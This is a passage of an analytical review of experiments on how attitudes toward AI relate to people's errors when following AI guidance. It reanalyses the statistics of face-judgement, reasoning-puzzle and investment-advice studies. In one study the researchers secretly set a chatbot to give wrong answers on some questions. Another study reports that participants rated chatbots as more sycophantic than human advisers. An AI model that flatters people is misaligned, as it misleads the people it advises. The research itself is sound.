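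However, 71% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the faces for their high scores. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 315 people in the earlier study's first experiment each judged 128 of the 800 faces. That is only about 50 judgements per face, so a face's score can easily be seven points above or below its true value. A face that people get right 60% of the time might score 67% by luck and be chosen, and an unlucky score might keep another face out. The chosen faces therefore include more lucky scores than unlucky ones, and that luck doesn't carry over to a new group of participants. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a general form of this problem, in which researchers select items by their results and then reuse the same results as evidence.

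A standard correction gives an idea of the size. The expected score on a retest is

overall average + r × (observed score − overall average)

where r is the share of the variation between faces that reflects real differences in difficulty. Suppose true accuracy varies from face to face with a standard deviation of 15 points around the overall average of 48%. With seven points of noise, r is 225 / (225 + 49), or 0.82, and faces that scored 71% would be expected to score 67% the next time. With a standard deviation of 20 points, they would score between 68% and 69%. Since 156 of the 800 faces fell in the chosen range, the spread was probably at least this wide. So 67% is a believable baseline after all, and the loss from guidance would be somewhere around one or two points.

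That estimate is sound only if the earlier scores came from untrained people and the new participants would have done equally well without guidance. The new participants might have done better, because they had seen examples of telltale flaws in badly made faces and had practised with feedback. In the earlier study, accuracy was 11 points higher among people who had a fuller version of this training.

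Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend a randomised control group, and no correction can replace one. Judging from how much accuracy varied between participants, testing 150 people without suggestions would have estimated the baseline to within about two points either way. Without that group, the experiment cannot show whether the guidance lowered the average score by a few points or had no effect on it.

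### Whether people used the guidance strategically

Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right suggestions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. The difference is highly significant, and Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance "strategically", relying on it more when it was useful.

The same pattern would appear if nobody had read the cards. A person who judges 67% of faces correctly and ignores the guidance will agree with 26.8 of the right suggestions and 13.2 of the wrong ones. The difference is 13.6, slightly more than the 13.0 that the researchers observed. In this design, the difference depends on accuracy alone:

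agreement with right guidance − agreement with wrong guidance = 80 × accuracy − 40

The test therefore shows only that participants did better than chance at telling the faces apart.

If participants had used the guidance strategically, it would have moved them more when it was right than when it was wrong. Compared with someone who ignores the cards and scores 67%, they agreed with 3.5 more of the right suggestions and 4.1 more of the wrong ones, so good and bad suggestions had about the same effect. The model predicts this for people who give every suggestion the same small weight. With unaided accuracy of 67% and a weight of 0.27, it predicts that they would agree with 30.4 right suggestions and 17.3 wrong ones. The comparison depends on the baseline, which is uncertain. If people would have scored 71% alone, guidance moved them by 1.9 faces when it was right and 5.7 when it was wrong.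 If they would have scored 64%, it moved them by 4.7 and 2.9, and only in this case would they have been picking out the good suggestions.

In their discussion, Pearson and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that people followed the guidance when they found a face difficult and disregarded it when they felt confident. That may well be right, and the model predicts it even if the weight given to the guidance is constant. But relying on the guidance for difficult faces does not help if it is as likely to be wrong as right.

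It also requires people to know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. The researchers assessed this with meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes. It has the same units as d′, and the two are equal when confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. Meta-d′ averaged 0.13 in the AI group and 0.09 in the human group, while d′ was about 0.9 in both. Pearson and colleagues emphasise that the meta-d′ values are positive and that accuracy rose with confidence, but the values are only about a tenth to a seventh of what the participants' accuracy would allow.

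### The link with attitudes

Pearson and colleagues used regressions to predict each person's d′ and c from three questionnaire scores: the positive GAAIS subscale, the negative GAAIS subscale, and propensity to trust other people. Only the negative subscale predicted d′. High scores on this subscale mean few misgivings about AI.

Across all participants, each additional point on the subscale was associated with a 0.15 lower d′ (standard error 0.05, p = 0.004). Among those who saw AI guidance, d′ was 0.19 lower per point (standard error 0.07, p = 0.008). Among those who saw human guidance, the relationship was not statistically significant, and the main text does not give its size.

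A one-point difference on the attitude scale corresponds to a drop of 0.19 in d′, which would lower accuracy from the AI group's average of about 66% to 63%, or by about three faces out of 80. One point is a big difference in attitude, equivalent to moving from "neutral" to "disagree" on all eight negative statements. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about one to six percentage points. Judging from the p-value, misgivings about AI account for around 5% of the variation in d′ within the AI group, so most of the difference between good and bad performers is due to other things.

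The result is reasonably solid as a correlation. Three questionnaire scores and two outcomes make six tests in the full sample, and a p-value of 0.004 is still significant after correction for six tests. The relationship also held, at −0.13, when the researchers added people's reported use of the guidance to the model. A later version added age, gender and ethnicity, but the main text does not report how this affected the attitude coefficient. In that version, d′ was 0.17 higher for women and fell by about 0.01 with each year of age. Age is unlikely to explain the link with attitude. Schepman and Rodway found that younger people view AI more favourably, and if that held in this sample, age would tend to hide the link.

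The evidence is much weaker for the claim that attitude matters only when guidance comes from an AI. Lancaster University announced that favourable attitudes were associated with poorer discrimination only in people who received AI guidance. According to the paper's abstract, AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans". Both statements are based on a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

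Such a contrast does not show that the groups differ. "Not significant" means that the data are compatible with no relationship, but they may be just as compatible with one as strong as in the other group. Makin and Orban de Xivry use simulated data to show that two groups can have nearly the same correlation while only one reaches significance. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) works through an example very close to the face experiment. One study gives p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and an identical study gives p = 0.2, which most would dismiss. The two estimates lie 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times as large, so the difference is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors. Two studies of the same thing would often differ by that much.

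Showing that the two slopes differ requires testing the difference directly, usually by adding an interaction between attitude and group to the regression. The main text reports no such test. Pearson and colleagues did add the guidance source to one of their models and found no significant improvement (p = 0.31), but that tests whether one group had a higher average d′, not whether attitude mattered more in one group than in the other. This omission is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles in which about half of those that needed such a test concluded that two effects differed without reporting one.

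The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. If the two groups were about equal in size and varied about equally in attitude, the slope for the full sample should lie halfway between their slopes. The slope was −0.15 overall and −0.19 in the AI group, so it would have been about −0.11 in the human group. The difference of 0.08 between the groups has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is far from significant. People with few misgivings about AI seem to have done somewhat worse in both groups, but the experiment was too small to show whether the gap was larger with AI guidance. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.08 would take several thousand participants.

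The abstract also compares the AI result with the finding that trust in humans did not affect discriminability among people who received human guidance. The two results come from different questionnaires as well as different groups. A person can be wary of new acquaintances and still accept the combined judgement of a hundred experts.

### What d′ and c measure in this experiment

Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a correct answer when the guidance is right, and a false alarm as an incorrect answer when the guidance is wrong. By these definitions, their d′ and c do not come from comparing responses to real and synthetic faces, which is the usual method in such a task.

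In both cases, the person agrees with the guidance. On this coding, d′ measures how much more readily a person agrees with right suggestions than with wrong ones, and c measures how readily the person agrees with suggestions of either kind. A negative c indicates a tendency to follow the guidance. Pearson and colleagues, however, interpret c in the usual way for this kind of task, as a bias toward one answer, and take their average of −0.28 to show a bias toward answering "real".

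The definitions in the text might be a slip, with the actual analysis done in the conventional way. The published averages offer a check. In the AI group, the hit rate by the paper's definition is 30.5 / 40, or 76.25%, and the false-alarm rate is 17.9 / 40, or 44.75%. The corresponding z values are 0.714 and −0.132, so

d′ = 0.714 + 0.132 ≈ 0.85

c = −(0.714 − 0.132) / 2 ≈ −0.29

| | d′ from average agreement | d′ reported | c from average agreement | c reported |
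|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Human guidance | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Everyone | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

The reported values are all slightly further from zero, as expected if the researchers calculated d′ and c for each person and then averaged them. The match for d′ is weak evidence, since the conventional method would give a similar number. The match for c is stronger evidence because there is no reason to expect a bias toward "real" to equal the tendency to follow suggestions, yet the two sets of figures agree closely in both groups and put the AI group further from zero.

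Other results also make more sense on this reading. Participants who said they did not use the guidance had a c 0.26 higher than those who always used it. Pearson and colleagues conclude that relying less on guidance made people less likely to call faces real, which is hard to explain when "real" and "synthetic" appeared on the cards equally often. If c measures agreement, people who said they ignored the guidance just agreed with it less. Similarly, people who readily trust others had a slightly lower c (by 0.05 per scale point, p = 0.03). The paper describes this as a greater inclination to see faces as real, but it more likely means that trusting people followed the suggestions a little more, whether from experts or an algorithm.

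Participants may still have favoured the answer "real", but the published averages combine real and synthetic faces, so they cannot show whether this happened. Pearson and colleagues have made their data and analysis code public, so anyone could find out by calculating separate averages for each type of face. The same files would allow a proper test of whether attitude mattered more in the AI group.

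The choice of coding matters less for d′. Half the suggestions were right for each type of face, so agreeing with right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones takes the same skill as telling the faces apart. However, a strong preference for one answer lowers d′ when it is calculated from agreement. Someone with a true discriminability of 0.9 and a conventional criterion of 0.5 in either direction would have an agreement-based d′ of about 0.8. Part of the link between attitude and d′ could therefore reflect a preference for saying "real" or "synthetic", but only a very strong preference could produce all of it.

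### Less from the faces, or more weight on the guidance

The data fit poorly with the obvious explanation of the attitude result, which is that people with few misgivings about AI relied more on its suggestions and so were misled more often.

In the model of weight and evidence, d′ calculated from agreement equals the strength of the evidence a person gets from the face, and c equals the negative of the weight they put on the guidance. Someone who gives the guidance more weight but sees the faces equally well will have a more negative c and the same d′. In the experiment, attitude predicted d′ and did not significantly predict c. The model predicts this pattern if people with fewer misgivings about AI got weaker evidence from the faces.

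A nonsignificant result is generally weak evidence that there is no effect, just as it is weak evidence that the groups differ. Here, though, for extra weight alone to lower accuracy by three points, one scale point of attitude would have to shift c by nearly 0.5. The standard deviation of c in the AI group was only about 0.4, so the regression is very unlikely to have missed so large an effect. It could have missed a shift of 0.1, but that would have lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

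However, people might not give every suggestion the same weight. Suppose someone copies the suggestion on some faces without looking, and judges the others unaided with 67% accuracy. Copying raises agreement with right and wrong suggestions alike, so c becomes more negative. It also lowers d′, because the copied answers use no information from the faces. If this person copies a fifth of the suggestions, d′ falls from 0.88 to 0.72 and c falls from 0 to −0.27. Occasional copying could therefore link attitude to d′, but it should also link attitude to c. To lower d′ by 0.19, the person would have to copy about a quarter of the suggestions, which would move c by about 0.3. Copying may contribute to the attitude result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

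There are two possible reasons why people with fewer misgivings would get less information from the faces. They may be worse at this kind of task, in which case they would also do worse without guidance. The apparent slope of −0.11 in the human group suggests this. They may also have looked less carefully because the card already gave an answer. Participants received £5 however accurate they were, so they had little financial reason to look more carefully. The guidance is responsible only under the second explanation, and telling the two apart requires people who judge the faces without guidance.

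The order of the tasks allows a third explanation, in which performance shaped attitude. Participants filled in the GAAIS just after seeing 80 suggestions, half of them wrong. Someone good at spotting synthetic faces would have been surer that many of the suggestions were mistaken. In the AI group, that person had a new reason to agree that "artificially intelligent systems make many errors", one of the eight statements on the negative subscale. Someone who could barely tell real faces from synthetic ones had less reason to suspect the algorithm. This would produce a link between misgivings and high d′ even if attitudes had no influence on anyone's judgement. The link would be stronger in the AI group, since people who saw human guidance would have blamed the experts. General attitudes probably don't change much in one session, but the link is small too. Giving people the questionnaire a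 week before they saw the faces would have ruled this out.

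## Whether attitudes predict reliance and errors in other studies

People who trust AI more are more likely to follow its wrong answers on reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, most of whom could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Unlike the face experiment, each of these experiments also measured how well people did without AI.

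### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded questions of this kind, and participants typed in their answers.

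Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. A control group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly justify either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Using the chat was optional, and participants didn't use it on nearly half the questions.

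People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including questions on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In this report's terms, they measured over-reliance. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's mind, because many people would have reached its wrong answer by themselves, given that the control group got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

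Averaged over right and wrong guidance, people with the chatbot scored about 51%, five points more than the control group. The guidance raised their scores by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered them by 14.3 when it was wrong, so it would have had no net effect at an accuracy of about 36%. Guidance that is right half the time can help here because the questions are open-ended and people often get them wrong on their own. The five-point gain is less certain than the two separate effects. Its apparent precision depends on treating every answer as independent, although each person gave seven answers.

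After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI on three items from the Trust in Automation Scale. Shaw and Nave report that the odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high when trust was one standard deviation higher (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). The odds are the probability of following a wrong answer divided by the probability of not following it. For example, someone who follows 80% of the wrong answers has odds of 4 to 1. For someone whose trust is one standard deviation higher, the odds would be about 14 to 1, or 93%.

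More trusting participants also opened the chat more often (odds ratio 1.64) and were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong (0.36). For someone with a 31.5% chance of getting such a question right, an odds ratio of 0.36 lowers that to about 14%. Trust was much more strongly related to accuracy here than attitudes were to performance in the face experiment.

Two other traits instead predicted fewer errors when the chatbot was wrong. One was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as measured by a two-minute test (1.96). The other was need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard (1.86).

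### Whether trusting users gained when the AI was right

A person who follows more of the wrong answers may also follow more of the right ones, so the effect of trust on overall accuracy depends on how often the guidance is right. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and found that the gap in accuracy between right and wrong guidance was wider among trusting people. The odds ratio between the two grew by a factor of 2.81 for each standard deviation of trust. They do not separately report how trust related to accuracy when the chatbot was right, so their analysis gives only part of what is needed to work out the overall effect.

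A wider gap could mean that trusting people gained more from correct guidance, lost more from incorrect guidance, or both. The table applies the factor of 2.81 to the average scores from Study 1 under two assumptions. The first assumes that trust raises accuracy when the guidance is right as much as it lowers accuracy when the guidance is wrong, measured in log odds. The second assumes that trust lowers accuracy when the guidance is wrong and has no effect when it is right.

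| | AI right | AI wrong | Average at q = 50% | Average at q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% | 67.1% |
| High trust, gains and losses | 80.4% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 74.5% |
| High trust, losses only | 71.0% | 14.1% | 42.5% | 65.3% |

In the first case, trusting people lose almost nothing when guidance is 50% accurate and gain more than seven points when it is 90% accurate. In the second, they lose at any accuracy below 100%. The Study 1 figure of 0.36 seems to favour the second case, because it is the reciprocal of 2.81 and would account for the whole gap. But it came from a model of how trust changes the gap, so it may describe how much the gap widens rather than the loss on just the questions where the guidance was wrong.

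Other results make it likely that trusting people did gain from right answers. In Study 2, which had 485 participants, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot when they consulted it (an odds ratio of about 2.5 for right and wrong answers combined). They were also more likely to be regular users, defined by Shaw and Nave as people who opened the chat on at least two questions. Trust averaged 4.44 among regular users and 3.45 among everyone else. The published test of that difference treats each person's answers as if they came from separate people, but the difference would still be more than five standard errors after correcting for this.

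In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants received rewards and feedback. The next table compares regular users with people who used the chat once or never. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the guidance accuracy at which the two groups would score the same.

| | Regular users, AI right | Regular users, AI wrong | Regular users, average | Others, average | Equal at q = |
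|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% | 41.7% | 34.0% | 37% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 44.7% | 36% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 54% |

Regular users did far worse than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but their average score was about the same or higher in every condition. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, they would have been well ahead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who found the puzzles hard may have used it more. The firmer conclusion is that the scores of people who trust AI depend more than other people's on whether the AI is right. The experiments don't show that people who trust AI reason worse with it overall.

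That is what the model of weight and evidence predicts if trusting people simply give guidance more weight. In the face experiment, however, people with fewer misgivings about AI did not detectably agree with the guidance more, but they were worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. In both experiments, a favourable view of AI went with more errors under wrong guidance, but the results point to different reasons.

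### Rewards, feedback and experience of errors

Study 3 comes closest to testing whether people stop trusting an AI after seeing it make mistakes, whatever they thought of it before. Half the participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had got it right. The others received neither rewards nor feedback.

Feedback and rewards together made people more selective. Participants who received both rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). If they had just become more suspicious of everything the chatbot produced, they would have followed fewer of the right answers.

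However, much of the improvement seems to have come from greater effort. On the one question that each participant answered without access to the chatbot, the group with rewards and feedback scored 64.2% and the other group scored 42.4%.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

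The group with rewards and feedback did better in every column, but wrong guidance lowered its score by about 19 points compared with working alone, versus about 12 in the group without them. Right guidance helped the rewarded group less, because they already knew more of the answers. As a result, the chatbot left the rewarded group's average score about the same and raised the other group's by seven points. These estimates are rough, since the unaided scores come from a single question per person and have standard errors of over three points.

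This pattern fits the break-even formula. Guidance that helps people who are mostly wrong can be useless to similar people who try harder, even if they are also better at rejecting its errors.

Because the experiment combined rewards with feedback, it cannot show which of them mattered. Participants may have learned that the chatbot was unreliable, or they may have checked its answers more carefully because money was at stake. They rated their trust only at the end, so the experiment also cannot show whether those who started out trusting AI were slower to adjust. Answering that would require a trust rating before the first question and a record of how each person's reliance changed after every error.

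Experience may also mislead people about which adviser to trust. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments, with 1,351 participants, on how people learn whom to trust when two advisers disagree. In the first, participants already had experience with the options, and they recommended the one that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. By that standard, an AI that is usually slightly better than a person but occasionally makes a very serious mistake would look like the better adviser.

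The chess players described earlier recovered slowly after their AI suddenly got worse, which also suggests that people learn slowly from an AI's errors. The researchers did not show that experience cancels out people's existing attitudes, either in chess or in the puzzles.

### Investment advice and stated preferences

Studies of financial advice have found a much weaker connection between what people think of AI and how much its advice influences them. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments, carried out with Andreas Kappes, in which 138 and 578 people played an investment game for real money. Participants first said whether they would prefer an AI or a human adviser. In each of 26 or 32 rounds, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from one type of adviser and then made a final choice.

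The measure of influence was weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first choice and the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

The weight is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first invests 100, sees advice to invest 200 and settles on 143 has a weight of 0.43, the average in the first experiment. This weight can be calculated directly from the person's answers, unlike the weight β in the model of face judgements.

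In the first experiment in Musso's 2024 conference abstract, people slightly preferred a human adviser to an AI on average (56.78 on a scale from 0, strongly prefer an AI, to 100, strongly prefer a human). Yet they moved about as far toward AI advice as toward human advice, and the second experiment gave the same result. Musso concludes that preference for an adviser and use of its advice are independent.

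In both experiments, people who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers moved further toward advice from the kind they preferred. These differences can cancel out in the average, so the finding that AI and human advice had equal influence overall does not show that attitudes are irrelevant.

The preference question was also a comparison between AI and human advisers, so a person who thinks highly of AI but even more highly of humans would score on the human side of the scale and might still follow an AI closely. Musso found that people's stated intention to take the advice predicted its influence better than their preference did. That makes sense, since the intention concerns the advice itself rather than which adviser is better.

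The contrast with Shaw and Nave, who found that trust strongly predicted whether people followed the chatbot, is therefore loose. The investment experiments also did not test the quality of the advice, so they show how far people moved toward it but not whether moving was a mistake. Sceptics who move as far as enthusiasts benefit just as much from good advice and are harmed just as much by bad advice.

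In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) varied the quality of investment advice. Their participants chose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. At those rates, the chatbot would have needed to recommend the better fund about 60% of the time to do no harm on average.

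In one version, participants used a chatbot provided by a bank that had disclosed an interest in the outcome. This gave them a good reason to distrust the chatbot, but its influence was no weaker. The researchers created this reason for distrust instead of relying on what participants already thought of AI. The result would be stronger evidence about trust if participants who saw the disclosure also reported trusting the chatbot less, since people may overlook such notices or not care about them.

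A higher average rating for an adviser does not always come with a larger average effect on decisions either. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. There is no correct donation, so the experiment does not measure error, and advice to give more could have cancelled out advice to give less.

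### Medicine and other traits

Medical studies are useful for answering this question because wrong advice can be dangerous and many experiments record whether the professional was right. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 medical studies and found that eleven measured health professionals' prior attitudes toward AI, but none tested whether those attitudes affected performance. The review therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim that enthusiastic clinicians make more errors with AI. Researchers could compare attitudes with diagnostic accuracy in those eleven studies, although many may be too small to detect a modest relationship.

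Other studies have examined a range of traits, but most measured what people believe or how far they follow advice. Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition*, gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. People with more positive attitudes toward AI found the AI predictions more valid and useful. This links attitude directly to unwarranted belief, but participants only rated the predictions and had no task in which believing them would lead to a wrong answer.

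The Chinese study *谁更听信AI* ("Who listens to AI more?") examined attachment style, meaning how secure people tend to feel in close relationships. People high in attachment anxiety, who worry about rejection and seek reassurance, gave more weight to AI advice but not to human advice. The first of the study's two experiments had 196 participants. If anxious people also like AI more, attachment anxiety could explain some of the apparent effect of attitudes on reliance. The result covers only how much weight people gave the advice, and whether anxious people were less accurate would depend on how good the advice was.

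### Why the results differ

The findings may conflict partly because attitude, preference and trust are different things. Shaw and Nave asked about trust in AI, which is closer to the decision to follow a chatbot than a general view of AI's benefits and dangers is. If attitude were related to reliance only through trust, then based on the correlations that Fabio and colleagues found, the relationship with reliance would be about two-thirds as strong for positive attitudes as for trust, and about one-third as strong for misgivings. A study that measured misgivings could then easily miss a real effect of trust.

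People may also take a different point of view when answering a questionnaire than when making a decision. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they only evaluated it as bystanders. A favourable answer to a general question about AI may therefore be weak evidence that someone would act on its advice.

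The experiments also differed in whether people had to ask for guidance. Shaw and Nave's participants could leave the chat closed, while Musso's saw advice in every round, and the face experiment showed a suggestion on every card. *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from AI?*, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, describes people as first deciding whether to use advice and then deciding how far to move toward it. Participants' beliefs about how well AI performs influenced their trust in its advice, but once they had accepted the advice, they treated it much like advice from another person. If attitudes mainly affect the first decision, they should matter more when people can choose whether to consult the AI.

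The puzzle data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In Study 1, a typical person with one standard deviation more trust would open the chat on about 65% of questions, up from 53%. On questions where the chatbot's advice was wrong, opening the chat more often would lower accuracy by three or four percentage points. Being more likely to follow the advice after opening the chat would lower it by at least another five. These are rough estimates from published averages, but they indicate that trust would still be related to errors if the chatbot's answer were always on the screen.

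The task may also matter. Participants in the investment game could move part of the way toward the advice, while those solving a puzzle had to accept or reject the chatbot's answer. A small difference in trust might change whether someone accepts a puzzle answer but barely affect how much they invest.

### Ability, age and knowledge of AI

Ability could confound all of this research. People who are bad at a task have more reason to value help with it, so they may trust AI more and also make more errors. Shaw and Nave's intelligence test helps rule out a simple version of this explanation. In Study 1, no correlation between the trait measures, which included trust and fluid intelligence, was larger than 0.19 in either direction. Even a correlation of that size between trust and intelligence, combined with the relationship between intelligence and accuracy under wrong guidance, could account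 for only about an eighth of the relationship between trust and accuracy.

A short test measures intelligence imprecisely, and it may miss the skill that the puzzles require, which is noticing that an attractive answer is wrong. Allowing for this would increase the share that ability can explain, but ability could explain everything only if the test's error were large. The face experiment included no comparable measure of ability.

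Knowledge of AI could either produce or hide a link between enthusiasm for AI and mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite research by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) showing that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. If these people are also worse at recognising AI's errors, low literacy could produce such a link. But as described earlier, Schepman and Rodway found that people with more computer expertise viewed AI more favourably, which would tend to hide it. Computer expertise and AI literacy are not the same, so a study would need to measure both to find out which matters.

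Age creates a similar problem. It probably weakened the observed relationship in the face experiment, but it could strengthen the relationship on a task that older people do better than younger people. Shaw and Nave list age, gender, personality and technological ability among the factors that future research should examine.

### When the questionnaire comes after the task

Shaw and Nave's participants rated their trust in AI after answering the puzzles, so their performance may have influenced their trust, as performance may have influenced attitudes in the face experiment. People who caught the chatbot's errors had a reason to report low trust that people who accepted every answer did not have.

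The problem is most serious for Study 3, in which half the participants were told when an answer they had taken from the chatbot was wrong.

How much an opinion changes probably depends on how specific it is. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people viewed AI's ethical advice more positively after seeing how good it could be. In one study it covers, nearly 650 people considered an ethical dilemma. Some were asked in the abstract whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72% of them said they would not prefer the AI. Other groups judged actual pieces of advice, and their views depended on what they had seen, just as trust in the phone-plan assistant depended on whether its recommendation had worked out.

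General attitudes appear harder to change through experience. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. Each worker received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and weeks later the researchers asked about the workers' attitudes toward using AI in public policy. Experience with the AI boss had little effect on those attitudes, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly.

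Together, these findings make reverse causation a bigger concern for Shaw and Nave's trust ratings than for the general attitudes in the face experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Margalit and Raviv waited weeks before asking, so they could have missed a change in opinion that lasted only an hour.

Data from Study 1 could show directly whether the session shaped participants' trust in AI. Chance determined whether the chatbot was right on each question, so some participants faced more wrong answers than others. If the session shaped their trust, these participants should have trusted AI less at the end. In a similar analysis, Shaw and Nave found no significant decline in confidence as the number of wrong answers increased, but they report no such test for trust.

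The missing estimate for questions where the chatbot was right would also help. If trust makes people give guidance more weight, trusting people should do better than others on these questions. If capable people instead trust the chatbot less because they noticed its errors, they should do well on these questions too, and trusting people should have little or no advantage.

### What random assignment would require

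Researchers can randomly assign people information that changes their opinion of AI, though they cannot assign a lifelong opinion. Margalit and Raviv's results suggest that facts would change opinions more effectively than a brief experience with an AI system. One group might read accurate material about AI's benefits, another about its failures, and a third about an unrelated subject. All three groups would then complete the attitude questionnaire before the task, to check whether the material had changed their views.

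The material must not teach people how to do the task. An article about AI's failures that explained the telltale flaws of synthetic faces could improve scores without changing attitudes. The material should also not include information about how accurate the guidance participants are about to see is. Otherwise the experiment would test the effect of what people know about that system, as Kokje and colleagues did with their accuracy labels.

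Some people in each group would then need to do the task without guidance. If the favourable material lowered their scores too, perhaps by making them less attentive, its effect would not depend on AI guidance. The others would see guidance of varying accuracy, ideally from well below the break-even point to well above it. The results would show whether a more favourable attitude makes people worse at judging in general or only makes their scores depend more on how accurate the guidance is.

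Such an experiment would have to be large. If the material shifted attitudes by 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and the fall of 0.19 in d′ per point in the face experiment were entirely causal, the expected difference between two groups would be only about 0.06 in d′. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 4,000 people, assuming that d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.65, which is roughly what the published results imply. Adding groups without guidance and several levels of accuracy would increase that number.

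Trust in one system is easier to manipulate than a person's general opinion of AI. Researchers can vary a chatbot's track record or disclose a conflict of interest, as Greubel and colleagues did, and the resulting changes may be several times larger. Such experiments could show whether distrusting a system protects people from its wrong guidance, but not whether a negative opinion of AI in general does the same.

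## How guidance displaces a person's own judgement

Even an experiment that large could show that a favourable attitude makes people less accurate without showing how. Guidance can displace someone's own judgement in at least four ways. They may start from the suggested answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The suggestion may make them accumulate evidence more slowly for the answer it contradicts. They may look at less of the evidence because an answer is already available, or they may stop asking whether they know enough to answer. The last two are forms of crowding out, in which a person's own effort, evidence gathering or doubt falls because guidance is available.

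Any of these can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers can't tell them apart by accuracy alone and must also measure response times, record what people looked at, or let people decline to answer.

### Starting points and blocked evidence

Evidence-accumulation models assume that a person keeps a running total of evidence for each possible answer and gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. Researchers fit these models to choices and response times together to estimate where the totals start, how fast they grow and how high the threshold is. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains that researchers can estimate the effect of an input such as automated advice by comparing decisions made with it to otherwise matched decisions made without it.

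Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and each second adds 40 units of evidence for the correct answer and 30 for the wrong one. Without guidance, the correct answer wins after 2.5 seconds. Anchoring would give the suggested answer a head start of, say, 20 units. If the suggestion is right, the correct answer wins after 2 seconds. If the suggestion is wrong, the correct answer still wins after 2.5 seconds, but a head start above 25 units would let the wrong answer win.

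Suppose the suggestion gives no head start but slows the growth of evidence against it by 8 units a second. If the suggestion is right, the correct answer wins after 2.5 seconds, no sooner than before. If it is wrong, the correct answer takes 3.1 seconds and only just beats the wrong one. So anchoring should speed up answers that agree with the guidance, while blocked evidence should mainly slow down answers that disagree with it.

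*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that AI advice moves people's starting point so close to the suggested answer that they need very little evidence of their own and answer quickly without checking. It proposes testing this by fitting an evidence-accumulation model but reports no data.

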